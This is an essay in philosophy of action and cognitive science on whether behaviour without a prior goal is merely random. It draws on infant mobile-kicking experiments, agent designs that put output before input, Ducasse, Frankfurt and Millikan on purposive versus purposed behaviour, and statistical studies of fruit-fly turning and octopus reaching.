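# Is Action Without a Prior Goal Just Random Movement? Purposive and Purposed Behaviour

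## Acting before having a goal, and the objection that this is random

In most accounts of action, a goal, meaning a result that behaviour is directed at, comes before the movement that serves it. A person wants something, works out how to get it, and moves. Output-first cognition is the view that a system can instead begin by producing behaviour and derive its goals from what follows. Critics reply that movement without a prior goal is only random. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between purposed behaviour, whose result the agent intended before acting, and purposive behaviour, which is organised in a way that leads toward a result whether or not anyone had that result in mind.

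### Kicking before knowing what kicks do

Young infants kick before they can know that kicking moves anything, and the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier built a well-known experiment on this. Her first subject was her son, who was about six weeks old and whom she was trying to keep from crying while she studied for exams. *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) reports that she tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile above him. He kicked more while the belt was attached and stopped when it was not.

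*Meaning from movement and stillness* (Sloan, Jones and Kelso, 2023) reports a version of the experiment with 16 infants aged three to four months. Cameras recorded the positions of the infants' feet and the mobile 100 times a second. In the first phase, the infants moved their legs even though the mobile hung still. An experimenter then set the mobile turning, taking care not to match the infant's movements. Foot movement fell by 34 per cent, so a moving mobile tended to quieten the infants rather than excite them. In the third phase, ribbons linked one foot to a sensor that drove the mobile's motor, so that bigger kicks made the mobile turn faster. The tethered foot travelled an average of 6.42 metres in the first minute, about as far as in a minute of the previous phase (6.07 metres), but 10.12 metres in each infant's most active minute. When the experimenters removed the ribbons and the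 mobile stopped, the foot kept moving at about the same high rate.

At some point in the third phase, at least some of the infants seem to have started kicking with a goal. One boy changed abruptly about 95 seconds in, when his foot began moving nearly twice as fast as before. Another infant was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. Most of them moved in short bursts with pauses between, and Sloan and colleagues think the infants learned as much from the pauses as from the kicks, because a baby that never stopped kicking could not find out that the mobile stops when the kicking does.

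The extra kicking might simply express joy. Jean Piaget explained his two-month-old son's arm-waving that way when the boy's arms were attached to hanging toys. Sen and Gredebäck report two results that count against this explanation. The increase appeared only in the limb tied to the mobile, and when the experimenters moved the ribbon to the other leg, the extra kicking moved with it. General excitement should have increased kicking in both legs. Sloan and colleagues go further and speak of conscious agency, but a record of foot positions cannot establish that. However one interprets the later kicking, the infant had no grounds for expecting the first tethered kick to move the mobile, because no earlier kick had moved it.

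These early kicks are spontaneous, meaning that the infant starts them without a stimulus. *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements* (2018) contrasts such movement with the Moro reflex, in which a sudden free fall makes a newborn fling its arms apart. Newborns left lying down move their arms regularly without any such prompt. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, say that spontaneous movements begin at about seven and a half weeks of gestation, and think it likely that goal-directed behaviour develops out of them. *Rethinking statistical learning as a continuous dynamic stochastic process* (2022) states as fact that the newborn's exploration has "no initial goal or desired target", which is very nearly the output-first view.

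### Want, plan, act

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on action begins by distinguishing raising an arm to reach for a book from having the arm go up because of a spasm or because somebody else is lifting the wrist. Many philosophers since Aristotle have held that the difference is the reason behind the movement. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason must also be one of the movement's causes. In the simplest version, these causes are a desire (to read the book) and a belief (that it is on the top shelf). Later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, thought these were not enough, because a person can have many desires and beliefs without having decided what to do. They added intention, a state that commits the agent to a course of action and then helps to guide and coordinate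 what the agent does.

Computer scientists, notably Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff in the 1990s, turned this picture into a design for software agents called the belief-desire-intention model. Every movement such an agent makes follows from an intention it has already formed. In each cycle, the agent revises its beliefs in response to events, lists the options that its beliefs and desires leave open, commits to some of them as intentions, carries out the next step of a plan that serves an intention, and drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

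The full picture fits a good deal of behaviour badly. A cat pouncing on a mouse is plainly behaving purposively, though few people would credit it with practical reasoning, and much human action is habitual or impulsive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that several researchers have therefore proposed simpler goal representations, in a motor, perceptual or map-like format, which a cat or an infant could have. These simpler goals still come before the movement, so the proposal doesn't support the output-first view.

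### Reversing the cycle

Ray X. Lee published a conference chapter titled *Inverted Cognition* in 2025, but a technical kind of reversal is older. In *Inverting the Interaction Cycle to Model Embodied Agents*, Georgeon and Cordier (2014) observed that most designs for artificial agents begin the cycle with input that represents the environment and end it with output. They suggested that the agent instead begin with output that specifies an experiment, then receive the result as input.

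Where the cycle starts affects what the agent's input depends on. IDEAL's *Agent and robot design according to the embodied paradigm*, a lesson in an online course on agents of this type, expresses the difference in two formulas. In the usual design, the agent receives an observation *o* = *f*(*s*), which depends only on the state *s* of the environment. In the reversed design, it receives a result *r* = *f*(*e*, *s*), which also depends on the experiment *e*. For example, a robot facing a wall would receive the input "wall" under the first formula, whatever it does. Under the second, it would receive a bump if it drives forward and nothing if it turns aside, and it must build any notion of a wall from many such results. These results are feedback, meaning effects of an action that change the rest of that action or the next one.

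Guillermin and Georgeon (2022) describe the scheme more fully in *Artificial Interactionism*. At step *t* the agent chooses an intended interaction *i*ₜ from a fixed set. Each interaction pairs a movement with the signal to expect from it, for example sweeping a touch sensor forward and feeling contact. The agent has no access to the environment's state *s*ₜ. It then registers an enacted interaction *e*ₜ from the same set, with probability *v*(*e*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *i*ₜ). The attempt succeeds if *e*ₜ = *i*ₜ and fails otherwise, for example if the sensor sweeps through empty air. The agent chooses its next intended interaction based on *e*ₜ and whatever it has stored from earlier steps. No part of the scheme rewards it for reaching a particular state of the world.

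The demonstration uses simulated sharks in a basin. A shark can flap itself forward, left or right, but it starts with no information about what any flap does. The designers give each outcome an inborn valence, a number that makes the shark tend to repeat or avoid it. Eating, touching another shark and seeing an object grow larger have positive valences, and bumping into a block has a negative one. With experience, a shark learns to approach food and other sharks and to avoid blocks, although nobody specified a place or a state of the basin as its goal.

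This certainly puts output before input, but it is less clear that it puts action before goal. The agent has an intended interaction at every step, which is a small goal held before acting, with its own test of success. At the outset, the shark has no goal about the world beyond the next flap, such as getting to the food. It develops those goals later from the results of flapping, and the valences influence which ones it acquires.

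*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) reverses the order of act and goal more directly. Its hypothesis is that people get many of their values by looking back at their own behaviour, treating it as the work of a coherent agent, and then adopting that fictitious agent's goals as criteria for what to do next. But the earlier behaviour may have had different goals. A person who discovers a vocation in ten years of odd jobs presumably had some goal each working day, even if it was only to earn wages.

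### The objection

The argument against all such proposals can be set out in four lines.

1. At any moment a body or a machine could make many different movements, and something must single out the one it makes.
2. Only a goal held beforehand can do that.
3. An output-first system has no such goal when it first moves.
4. So its first movement is random.

Line 1 is hard to dispute, and a driving example makes line 2 attractive as well. Antikythera's *Other Minds* describes DAVE-2, a self-driving car built by Nvidia, whose neural network converted the image from a front-facing camera directly into a steering wheel position. This works on an ordinary road. At a T-junction, a human driver would consider where they are going, but a network of this kind, with no larger context, cannot react sensibly. It will still output a wheel position, determined by its trained connections. The example therefore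 shows that without a goal there may be no good reason to turn left, but not that the direction of the turn is undetermined.

Psychologists have a cleaner counterexample to line 2. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then spoils the food or feeds the rats until they are full. Rats that press for the sake of the food stop, but rats with very long training carry on, because the surroundings now trigger the press directly and the food no longer plays a part. A defender of line 2 can fairly answer that food was the rats' goal while the habit was forming. That answer is weaker for infants in their first months, whose bodies favour some movements without any such history. *Infant Exploratory Learning* (2014) notes that infants this young prefer to work their leg joints in phase, for instance extending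 hip and knee together.

So line 2 is false as it stands, because something other than a goal can single out a movement. The objection survives, though, because a critic can reply that movements singled out in such ways are still random in the sense that matters. That leaves the question of which sense matters.

### Three charges under one word

A critic who calls a movement random may mean that it is statistically random, showing no more order than a stated chance process would produce. The process has to be stated because the same kicks can pass as random against one process and fail against another. Suppose the process is that each leg moves independently. By that standard, the kicking in the study by Sloan and colleagues was not random, because the velocities of the two feet had an average correlation of 0.49 while the mobile hung still and was not tied to either foot. This order doesn't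 need a goal to explain it, since the two legs share a pelvis and a nervous system.

The critic may instead mean that the movement is blind, meaning that the system produces it without regard to whether it will succeed. Blind behaviour can be highly regular. A wind-up toy marching into a wall is blind. The rat that keeps pressing its lever when it no longer wants food is blind with respect to food, and the infant's first tethered kick is blind with respect to the mobile.

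The most serious objection is that the movement is not the agent's own action but something that happens to her, like a spasm. This is a separate question from whether the movement is statistically random. Hiccups are fairly regular but are not actions, while someone who tosses a coin to choose each turn of a walk is acting entirely on her own, even though her route is random. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action when the agent guides it. On that view, how a movement began does not settle whether it is the agent's own.

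The three charges are therefore distinct, and much of the objection's force comes from treating them as one. Its premises make it plausible that a first movement is blind to results the agent has not yet encountered. It doesn't follow that the movement is noise or a twitch, although the word "random" also suggests both.

A similar objection appears in the free-will debate. R. E. Hobart in 1934 and A. J. Ayer in 1954 argued that a choice nothing determines is an accident, for which the chooser can hardly be responsible. But they were objecting to a lack of causes, whereas an infant's kick may have ample causes in the nervous system and still lack a goal.

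### Can there be exploration without a goal?

Gozli and Dolcini (2018), in *Reaching Into the Unknown*, make the best case that action needs a goal from the start. They begin with a common distinction in psychology between exploitation, the pursuit of a set goal by known means, and exploration, the discovery of new goals or means. Some researchers treat exploration as activity without a goal. Gozli and Dolcini object that exploration deprived of goals "would hardly qualify as genuine action", and argue that these researchers have looked for the goal at only one level.

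They argue that goals form a hierarchy. The same act can be flipping a switch, turning on a light, brightening the room and making it easier to read. These descriptions run from low-level goals, close to the body, to high-level goals further out in the world and in time. In exploitation a person relies on known links between the levels, while in exploration those links are loose. Someone who walks home by an unfamiliar route still has low-level goals at every corner and the skill to achieve them, but these goals are only loosely tied to a particular high-level goal. The walker may therefore come across an art gallery and gain a new reason to go that way.

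They apply this to experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which people steered a dot on a screen. Some participants had to hit a small square. Others had no square and moved the dot wherever they liked, which Wen and colleagues called the "no-goal condition". Participants reported a stronger sense of agency without the square than with it. On the hierarchical account the label is wrong, because these participants still had the low-level goal of controlling the dot. That seems right, at least for adults who had agreed to move a dot.

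Gozli and Dolcini nevertheless concede a lot to the output-first view. They say that people acquire high-level goals through exploration, and that exploitation depends on a history of exploration. They separate agency, the awareness that an outcome resulted from one's own action, from control, the awareness of how movements and outcomes are linked. A person who presses an unmarked button and sees a light go on has agency without control, because she realizes that she turned on the light but had no idea that she would. If the pairing recurs, she can later press the button to turn on the light. As with the infant and the mobile, the goal of producing the distant result arrives after the act that first produced it. But Gozli and Dolcini do not accept that every goal could arrive in this way.

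Gozli and Dolcini's argument faces two difficulties as support for the objection. The first concerns the bottom of the hierarchy. If people acquire the goal of lighting a room by noticing what their button presses do, an infant may acquire the goal of straightening its knee by noticing what its first kicks do. Then either some low-level goals are inborn or the whole hierarchy rests on movements made without a goal. Their three premises (that goals are hierarchical, that exploration involves low-level goals, and that it generates new ones) are compatible with both possibilities, and the second is enough for an output-first theorist. She may have to stop calling the very first kicks "actions", but that is a minor concession.

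The other difficulty is that the high-level goals they allow explorers can be extremely vague. Their example is discovering something new, interesting or fun on the walk home. Even if that counts as a goal, it cannot single out a movement, as line 2 of the objection requires, because almost any turning would serve it equally well. A critic who accepts goals this vague to save the principle that all action has a goal has given up the claim that the goal singles out the movement.

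### What a reply has to show

To answer the charge of statistical randomness, a defender of output-first cognition has to name a chance process and show that the behaviour is more ordered than that process would produce. Order of some kind is easy to find, as the correlated feet show, and it proves little about purpose. Evidence of purpose requires order with respect to a result, which may take time to appear. So the defender can concede that the first movements are as random as coin tosses, provided that the later ones are not.

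The charge of blindness needs a different answer, because the first kick is blind to the mobile however we describe it. The defender has to show that, over a series of movements, the consequences of the early ones alter the later ones. This could happen through feedback, if the turning of the mobile changes the next kick. It could also happen through selection, in which variants are kept or dropped because of their consequences. Kicks that turn the mobile would then recur, and other leg movements would fade. Either way, the evidence must show that the result changed the movements, rather than general arousal, which is why moving the ribbon to the other leg is a better test than counting kicks. The defender must also explain the standard of correction, which determines which outcomes count as error or success. In the sharks, this standard is the list of valences. If the standard turns out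 to be a goal that the system had all along, the critic can restate the second premise in a stronger form.

Frankfurt's condition suggests that evidence that an agent can adjust or halt a movement while it is happening would show that the movement is the agent's own, even if the agent did not foresee where it would lead. Showing that the movement started inside the body is not enough, because a spasm starts there too. The boy whose kicking sped up after 95 seconds provides a little evidence of such control. Before that, in his first minute on the ribbon, he stopped kicking each time the mobile began to turn and started again only when it had stopped. He may have been guiding his kicks, or this may only have been the freezing that the mobile had produced when the experimenter was turning it, and the two are hard to tell apart by watching his feet.

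## Purposive behaviour and purposed behaviour

An infant could come to kick in a way that keeps a mobile turning without ever having meant to turn it. Such kicking would be purposive but not purposed, because being purposed depends on what the agent had in mind beforehand, while being purposive depends only on how the movements relate to the result. Behaviour can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations.

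| | Organised toward the result (purposive) | Not organised toward the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended beforehand (purposed)** | Posting a letter | Blowing on dice to make them land on six |
| **Not intended beforehand** | A spider's walk | A muscle spasm |

Someone posting a letter intends to put it in a postbox, and if the nearest one is sealed, she walks to another. A spider also works its way around obstacles, though presumably without having decided where to go. A gambler who blows on his dice has a six firmly in mind, but blowing does nothing to produce one.

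These labels apply only relative to a particular result. The gambler's blowing on the dice is useless for getting a six, but it is well organised for getting air onto them.

Authors use these words in conflicting ways. C. J. Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1925) uses "purposive" to mean purposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action calls a spider's walk "purposeful", although in everyday English a purposeful walk is a determined one. Stephen Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* doesn't count learned responses to stimuli as purposive, but it does count much of what infants, dogs and rats do. "Insects behave purposively" can therefore be true in one author's terms and false in another's, even if they agree about everything insects do.

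### From Kant to Ducasse

The phrase "purposiveness without a purpose" comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). For Kant, a purpose is an object that exists because somebody had a concept of it, as a table exists because a carpenter had a table in mind. But he thought some things have a form that we can understand only as if a will had arranged it, even when we do not claim that one did. He used the idea mainly to explain beauty. A flower strikes us as suited to our powers of perception, though we need not think of it as being for anything.

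Kant also compared living things with artefacts and, as Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents*, thought that both have an intricate order which matter alone would be very unlikely to produce. A knife gets its purpose from the person who makes or uses it, but an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity, and each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others. Kant thus separated purposiveness from purpose, but only in describing how we have to think about flowers and animals, whereas anyone who calls a spider's walk purposive is making a claim about the spider.

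By the early twentieth century, philosophers were looking for purpose in observable behaviour. In 1917 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry published an article called "Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation". A creature can have both tendencies and adaptations without thinking ahead. Ducasse had a stricter view of purpose. He was answering the psychologist E. R. Guthrie, who had counted the body's self-restoring equilibria, such as the proportion of salts in the blood, as purposive.

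Ducasse compared these equilibria to a water tank with a ball float. When someone draws off water, the ball sinks and opens the intake pipe, so the disturbance itself restores the water level. Ducasse saw no purpose in this automatic process. He thought we call the restored level an "end", and not merely an effect, because we are interested in it and want it to occur. He also described a hospital ward where all the soldiers had wounds in non-vital organs, because those wounded in vital organs had died. A pious man took the pattern as evidence of God's mercy. Similarly, living animals have well-balanced blood because those that lose the balance sicken or die.

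Ducasse traced the mistake to a confusion between two kinds of law. "Only if moisture is present will a plant live" tells us what the plant's life depends on. It cannot explain why the moisture is there, because the plant's survival comes later, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. It is tempting to fill the gap with an intelligence that wanted the plant to live. That would be a genuine explanation, but it relies on another law, namely that an agent who wants *Y* and believes that *Y* depends on *X* is likely to do *X*. Here *Y* matters only as something that the agent believes in and wants, and it may never happen at all. An act *X* is purposive in Ducasse's sense if it meets three conditions:

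1. The agent believes in a law connecting *X* with a result *Y*.
2. The agent wants *Y* to occur.
3. That belief and that desire jointly cause the agent to do *X*.

Ducasse accepted descriptions of belief and desire in terms of either consciousness or nerve currents, as long as both belief and desire are present. He applied the conditions to a squirrel storing nuts. He thought nobody would say that the squirrel, in autumn, wants to avoid starving next winter or believes the nuts will prevent it. So its storing is not purposed, unlike a prospector's digging for gold.

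That seems right about the winter, especially for a young squirrel that has never lived through one. But the squirrel may well want this nut in the ground and expect digging to get it there, in which case it purposes the burying but not the provisioning. The lever-pressing rats are a better test because experimenters can remove the desire. A rat that stops pressing when the food is spoiled seems to have met all three conditions while it was pressing. A rat that keeps pressing anyway, after very long training, fails the third condition and probably the second.

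Later defenders of Ducasse's view include Richard Taylor, who in 1950 criticised cybernetics for leaving belief and desire out of purpose. Ducasse was right that a benefit is not evidence of forethought, but he concluded too quickly that only our own interest distinguishes the water level from the tank's other effects. Every refill also wears down the valve's hinge slightly. If dirt half blocks the intake pipe, the valve stays open longer and the water level still recovers, but nothing in the tank changes to keep the wear on the hinge constant. This difference between the water level and the wear does not depend on our interest in either.

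### Guidance

Frankfurt identified purposive behaviour by this kind of compensation. In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, he accepted that actions have causes but denied that they need causes of any particular kind.

His definition, quoted in full in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013), has two parts. The course of the behaviour must be open to adjustments that offset interference, and whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments. Suppose that a gust blows a paper boat off course, rebounds from a wall and blows the boat back on course. The gust explains both the drift and the return, so the boat was not behaving purposively. A rower who meets the same gust and pulls harder on one oar is behaving purposively.

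The adjustments need not occur. In Frankfurt's example, a driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

A movement can be purposive without being the agent's action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. This is purposive, but a mechanism in her guides the movement. For it to be her action, she must guide it herself. Frankfurt thought that the same contrast applies to spiders. A spider walking along the ground moves its own legs, but if a boy ties strings to them and pulls, they may move in the same pattern without the spider doing anything. Frankfurt concluded that action cannot depend on deliberation, or on any other capacity that people have and spiders lack.

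One can resist this by arguing that spiders may have intentions. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* raise this possibility and cite research on spider cognition. It is a reasonable suggestion, since some jumping spiders take a detour to their prey even when this puts the prey temporarily out of sight. Frankfurt could have used a simpler animal, perhaps a woodlouse. But the simpler the animal, the harder it is to tell whether the animal guides its legs or a mechanism inside it does, and Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour provides no way to distinguish the two.

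John Hyman proposed that human actions are those that result from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems, which would exclude movements of the pupils without appealing to intention or the will. Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* criticises this proposal. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews several theories that develop Frankfurt's idea, finds problems in the versions proposed so far, and recommends Anscombe's approach instead.

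Frankfurt's account partly fits the output-first view, because an infant could start a kick for no reason and begin to guide it halfway through. However, an adjustment has to restore some course, and something must determine that course by the time the adjustment occurs. Frankfurt therefore removes the requirement that a goal come before the movement, but he doesn't show that behaviour can be purposive without any goal.

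### Biological purposes and represented purposes

In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Ruth Millikan defines the biological purpose of a behaviour as whatever beneficial effect it had often enough, over the evolution of the species, to help explain why the species still has the mechanism that produces it. The purpose of a frog's tongue-flicking is to take in flies because ancestral tongue-flicking took in flies, and the frog does not have to think of this result.

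Millikan argues that nobody can describe behaviour without relying on such purposes. Her example is a mouse called Amos, who runs across her kitchen floor away from the cat, but also toward a broom, the kitchen clock, London and endless other things. Only the first description picks out what Amos is doing, because his ancestors' running sometimes took them away from predators, and this helps explain why he has the equipment to run. The fact that it sometimes also took them toward large cities doesn't help explain this.

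A regular response isn't necessarily behaviour in Millikan's sense. The knee jerk is one of the most reliable responses in the body, but she denies that it is behaviour because it has no function that she knows of. The example is weaker than the principle, since physiologists think the reflex behind it helps to keep people upright.

Learning can supply biological purposes too. Suppose someone rewards your blinks with a smile until you blink more often. Millikan says your blinking now has the purpose of producing smiles, because that is how your learning systems are designed to work, though you need not think of smiles when you blink. If she is right, behaviour can acquire a purpose from its own results without the agent representing that purpose, which is close to what an output-first theorist needs. But that purpose still depends on learning systems shaped by past selection.

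Millikan uses the term "intentional purposes" for biological purposes that an animal achieves by making and using inner representations. She explains them using the honey bee's dance, whose angle varies with the direction of the nectar. The dance works as a map that other bees use to reach the nectar, but this map is outside the bees that read it. An animal that made such a map inside itself and then acted on it would have a primitive thought of a goal.

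This would still fall far short of a human intention. A bee's dance shows both where the nectar is and where to fly, without separating fact from instruction. People can hold a belief without any use for it, or a desire without any idea of how to fulfil it, and must combine beliefs with desires to act. They can also think that something is *not* so, which no dance can express. An animal with an inner map this simple would have a represented goal, but whether its flight is purposed depends on how much we require of an intention. The line between purposive and purposed behaviour is probably blurred here, and Millikan expects many animals to fall in between.

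A movement can be purposive on her account but not on Frankfurt's, or the reverse. A frog's tongue flick has a biological purpose even if it is too fast to correct once launched. The float in Ducasse's tank compensates for interference but has no ancestors. "Organised toward a result" covers both cases, so it is worth asking whether someone who calls behaviour purposive is referring to its history or to its capacity to correct itself.

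### Acting with a goal but no known reason

Butterfill argues that even behaviour with a clear goal comes in two kinds. In one example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows she wants to console him but has no idea why a kiss would help, and could only work that out afterwards, as she might for somebody else's behaviour. Once she has worked it out, she goes on kissing him for a reason she is aware of. Butterfill calls the first kiss information-based but unreflective, and the later ones actions done for reasons.

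He arrives at the distinction through a dispute between two groups of philosophers about what makes a fact someone's reason for acting. Suppose that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, and that she likes lilies but also appreciates any flowers. Mentalists, among whom Butterfill counts Davidson, say that which of these facts is Ashwin's reason for buying lilies depends on what is in his mind. Teleologists, including Millikan, say that it depends on the function of the action. On a much simplified version of Millikan's view, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if similar purchases succeeded in the past because the recipients liked lilies, and that success explains why he buys them now.

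The two sides might agree in every case about which facts explain the action and disagree only about why those facts explain it. Butterfill proposes that each side is right about a different kind of action. The teleological explanation suits Ayesha's first kiss, and the mental explanation suits the later ones. He admits that an apparently unresolvable dispute is only circumstantial evidence that there are two things to explain.

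Butterfill argues that behaviour can be purposive without awareness of reasons, though a mentalist might call such behaviour a mere response to a stimulus, however complicated it looks. The argument relies on a standard test, under which behaviour is purposive if the agent has a goal that could lead to any of a range of actions and normally leads to whichever is most appropriate. The test does not require thoughts about reasons. People running for a bus meet this test even if they could not say whether they hoped to reach the door in time or to catch the driver's eye.

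Both of Butterfill's kinds of behaviour still involve a goal that the agent already has. Ayesha intended to console Tom before she kissed him, so her first kiss was purposed. Butterfill removes some of the planning from the traditional picture of wanting, planning and acting, but he still puts wanting first.

### Idle acts

Luca Ferrero, in *Action*, describes it as uncontroversial that an action is directed at a goal. Ordinary behaviour such as doodling makes this less obvious. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone can refuse the question by saying "I wasn't aware I was doing that", but someone who is doodling can accept it and answer "For no particular reason". Anscombe compared this to answering "None" when asked how much money is in one's pocket.

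Doodling for no particular reason is therefore intentional without serving any further purpose. But the doodler still means to make marks, and a defender of the general claim can say that the marks are the goal, so doodling isn't a clear case of action without a goal.

Brian O'Shaughnessy described a harder case in *The Will* (1980), which he called sub-intentional acts. For example, you may notice that your tongue has been moving around your mouth for some time. You did not intend this, and if someone had asked why you were doing it, you would have had to say that you didn't know you were. But you can stop as soon as you notice, unlike with a spasm. O'Shaughnessy held that such movements are acts, although they are not intentional under any description.

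In a 2009 essay on what she calls the "over-mentalization" of agency, Helen Steward agrees that idle movements of this kind are actions, and she objects to the assumption that a movement can be an action only if some suitable mental item lies behind it. It is hard to see what evidence there is for an unnoticed wish to move the tongue, apart from the movement itself. Peter Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, gives another reason to be suspicious of positing such a wish. He argues that habitual, speeded, skilled and directly emotion-caused actions are often not intentional, and that people overlook this because they so readily explain actions, even their own, by beliefs and desires.

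The chapter *Moral Interiority* describes a person idly peeling the label off a bottle of ginger beer. The peeling is directed at removing the label, but its cause may be anxiety, habit or the damp bottle. If someone takes the bottle away, the person may feel no disappointment or frustration. This behaviour looks purposive without being purposed, since the fingers will usually follow the loose edge and start again when it tears.

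The tongue movement is different because it may have no goal. Frankfurt's definition requires a course that interference could push the movement off, and an aimless movement has none. The tongue movement seems to be yours only because you can stop it. So either some actions are neither purposive nor purposed, or we must say that the movement's goal is for the tongue to move as it happens to be moving. That would save the claim that every action has a goal, but a spasm could have a goal of that kind too.

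### What the causal theory explains

None of this refutes the causal theory of action as an account of purposed behaviour, where the theory does something that guidance cannot. Davidson also holds that an act is intentional under a description only if the belief that helps to cause the act fits that description. To flip a switch intentionally, I must believe that flipping the switch, and not just turning on the light, will bring about something I want.

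The best argument for adding causes concerns people who have more than one reason. Suppose a man waves his hand when he wants both to greet a friend across the street and to drive off a wasp. Both desires make sense of the wave, but he may have acted on only one of them. On Davidson's theory, he acted on the one that caused the wave. Frankfurt's test cannot identify that desire so easily, because the man could be guiding his hand equally well in either case.

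The well-known difficulty for the causal theory is that the right reason can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. A suitable desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci argues that such cases trouble us because the agent has lost control, and that the causal theory leaves out control.

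Causal theorists can try to add control to their theory. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require, among other things, that the agent be following a plan that is part of an intention, and the climber isn't following one. Di Nucci thinks that such proposals fail, but he concedes that our intuitions about control do not by themselves refute the causal theory. Any causal theory that includes control is also much closer to Frankfurt's view. The two still disagree about whether a mental state with the right content must guide the behaviour, and in the case of the wandering tongue it is very hard to find such a state.

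### Is unpurposed behaviour action?

Theories of action often try to explain different things. Speaks (2009), in *What is a theory of intentional action?*, lists several possibilities, including acts to which Anscombe's "Why?" applies, acts that the agent knows about without observation, and acts done for a reason. Nobody has shown that these are always the same acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency distinguishes two senses of "agent". The very broad sense covers anything that causes anything, which would include the water tank. The usual sense covers only those who perform intentional actions, which may exclude the spider.

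Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. That counts in favour of a category between intentional action and mere movement, and guidance by the agent is the most promising way to define it. Purposiveness alone is too weak a test, because the widening of a person's pupils is purposive but is not something the person does. If guidance is the test, the spider's walk counts as action whether or not it is purposed.

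A critic can still reserve the word "action" for purposed behaviour, but must then accept that walking spiders and people absent-mindedly peeling labels do not act. This narrower definition does not make their behaviour random.

Any definition will have hard cases. A sleeper who feels cold pulls up the blanket, and pulls harder if it catches on the mattress. The movement is purposive and she did not intend it beforehand, but whether she is guiding it depends on how awake she has to be to count as guiding it.

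## Tests that tell purposive behaviour from random movement

Researchers can test the claim that movement without a prior goal is only random. If the claim were true, such movement should look like the output of a chance process and should not change when its results change. For example, an observer cannot see whether a sleeper means to pull up her blanket, but he can hold down a corner and find out whether she pulls harder.

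### Flies in an empty drum

*Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye, Hsieh and colleagues, 2007) compared the turning of fruit flies with several chance processes. The researchers glued each fly to a copper hook and suspended it in a small drum with blank, evenly lit walls. The fly could beat its wings but not travel, and a meter recorded how hard it twisted left or right. Nothing the fly did changed what it saw. The researchers recorded 13 flies for half an hour each, and every fly made at least 300 sharp bursts of turning. In free flight, such a burst can turn a fly by 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second.

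The flies left too many long gaps between bursts to fit a Poisson process, in which a burst is equally likely at every moment, whatever has gone before. Statisticians model the clicks of a Geiger counter this way, and the bursts might have been spaced similarly if, as one common explanation holds, the brain responds to stimuli and anything left over is noise. On a general measure of randomness, the flies were also further from the ideal than sequences that a computer had generated from a Poisson process.

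A more flexible chance process, the Cox process, lets the likelihood of a burst drift at random, and it did produce enough long gaps. To test it, Maye and colleagues shuffled each fly's gaps, which keeps their lengths but destroys their order. If the original order were random, shuffling should have made little difference to the correlation dimension, a measure of pattern. The researchers could rule out a random order for the flies, but not for their simulated Cox process, so the length of a fly's gap depended partly on the lengths of its other gaps.

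Maye and colleagues also tried to imitate the flies with a cascade of Poisson processes, each setting the rate of the next, which has some memory. Even the closest version had weaker long-range correlations than the flies. Finally, they fitted models to part of each record and used them to predict the rest. Nonlinear models predicted better than linear ones. They concluded that the turning comes mainly from a few unstable processes inside the fly, with some noise added. Such a system follows rules but, like the weather, is hard to predict because tiny differences grow.

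Their claim that the forecasting result excludes every essentially random model is too strong, since each comparison rules out one family of chance processes and someone can always propose a more complicated one. Their own computer model of the fly also could not combine fly-like turning with the nonlinear signature, as tuning it to produce either one removed the other. But they did show that the most natural chance models are wrong about how a fly turns when it has nothing to respond to.

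### Order is not yet purpose

This doesn't show that the flies were turning for a purpose. Maye and colleagues suggest that they may have been searching for a way out, because mixing many short flights with a few very long ones is mathematically an excellent way to find sparse, randomly scattered targets. *Free-Flight Odor Tracking in Drosophila* reports a similar pattern in flies released into an arena one metre across, and treats it as a strategy for finding the source of a smell.

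However, the pattern could simply be what decision-making circuits produce when idle. If so, it would occur even if it never helped an insect to find anything. *Evidence for a pervasive ‘idling-mode’ activity template in flying and pedestrian insects* (Reynolds, Jones and colleagues, 2015) used theories about such circuits to predict the pattern in the spontaneous movement of any species, whether it walks or flies. The gaps between a tethered fly's turns would look the same under either explanation.

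The octopus arm provides a clearer case of order without an aim. An octopus reaches for something by sending a bend along its arm. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between arm and brain, then triggered the arm mechanically or electrically. It extended almost exactly as an intact animal's arm does. The movement was far from statistically random, even though the arm was not reaching for anything.

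Intact octopuses also extend their arms in this stereotyped way without an external target, according to *Organization of octopus arm movements* (1996). The brain seems to control only three or four features of a reach, and *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* reports that two of them set the direction of the arm's base. An extension is a reach for a crab because the octopus aims it at the crab, and an observer can't tell that from the shape of the movement.

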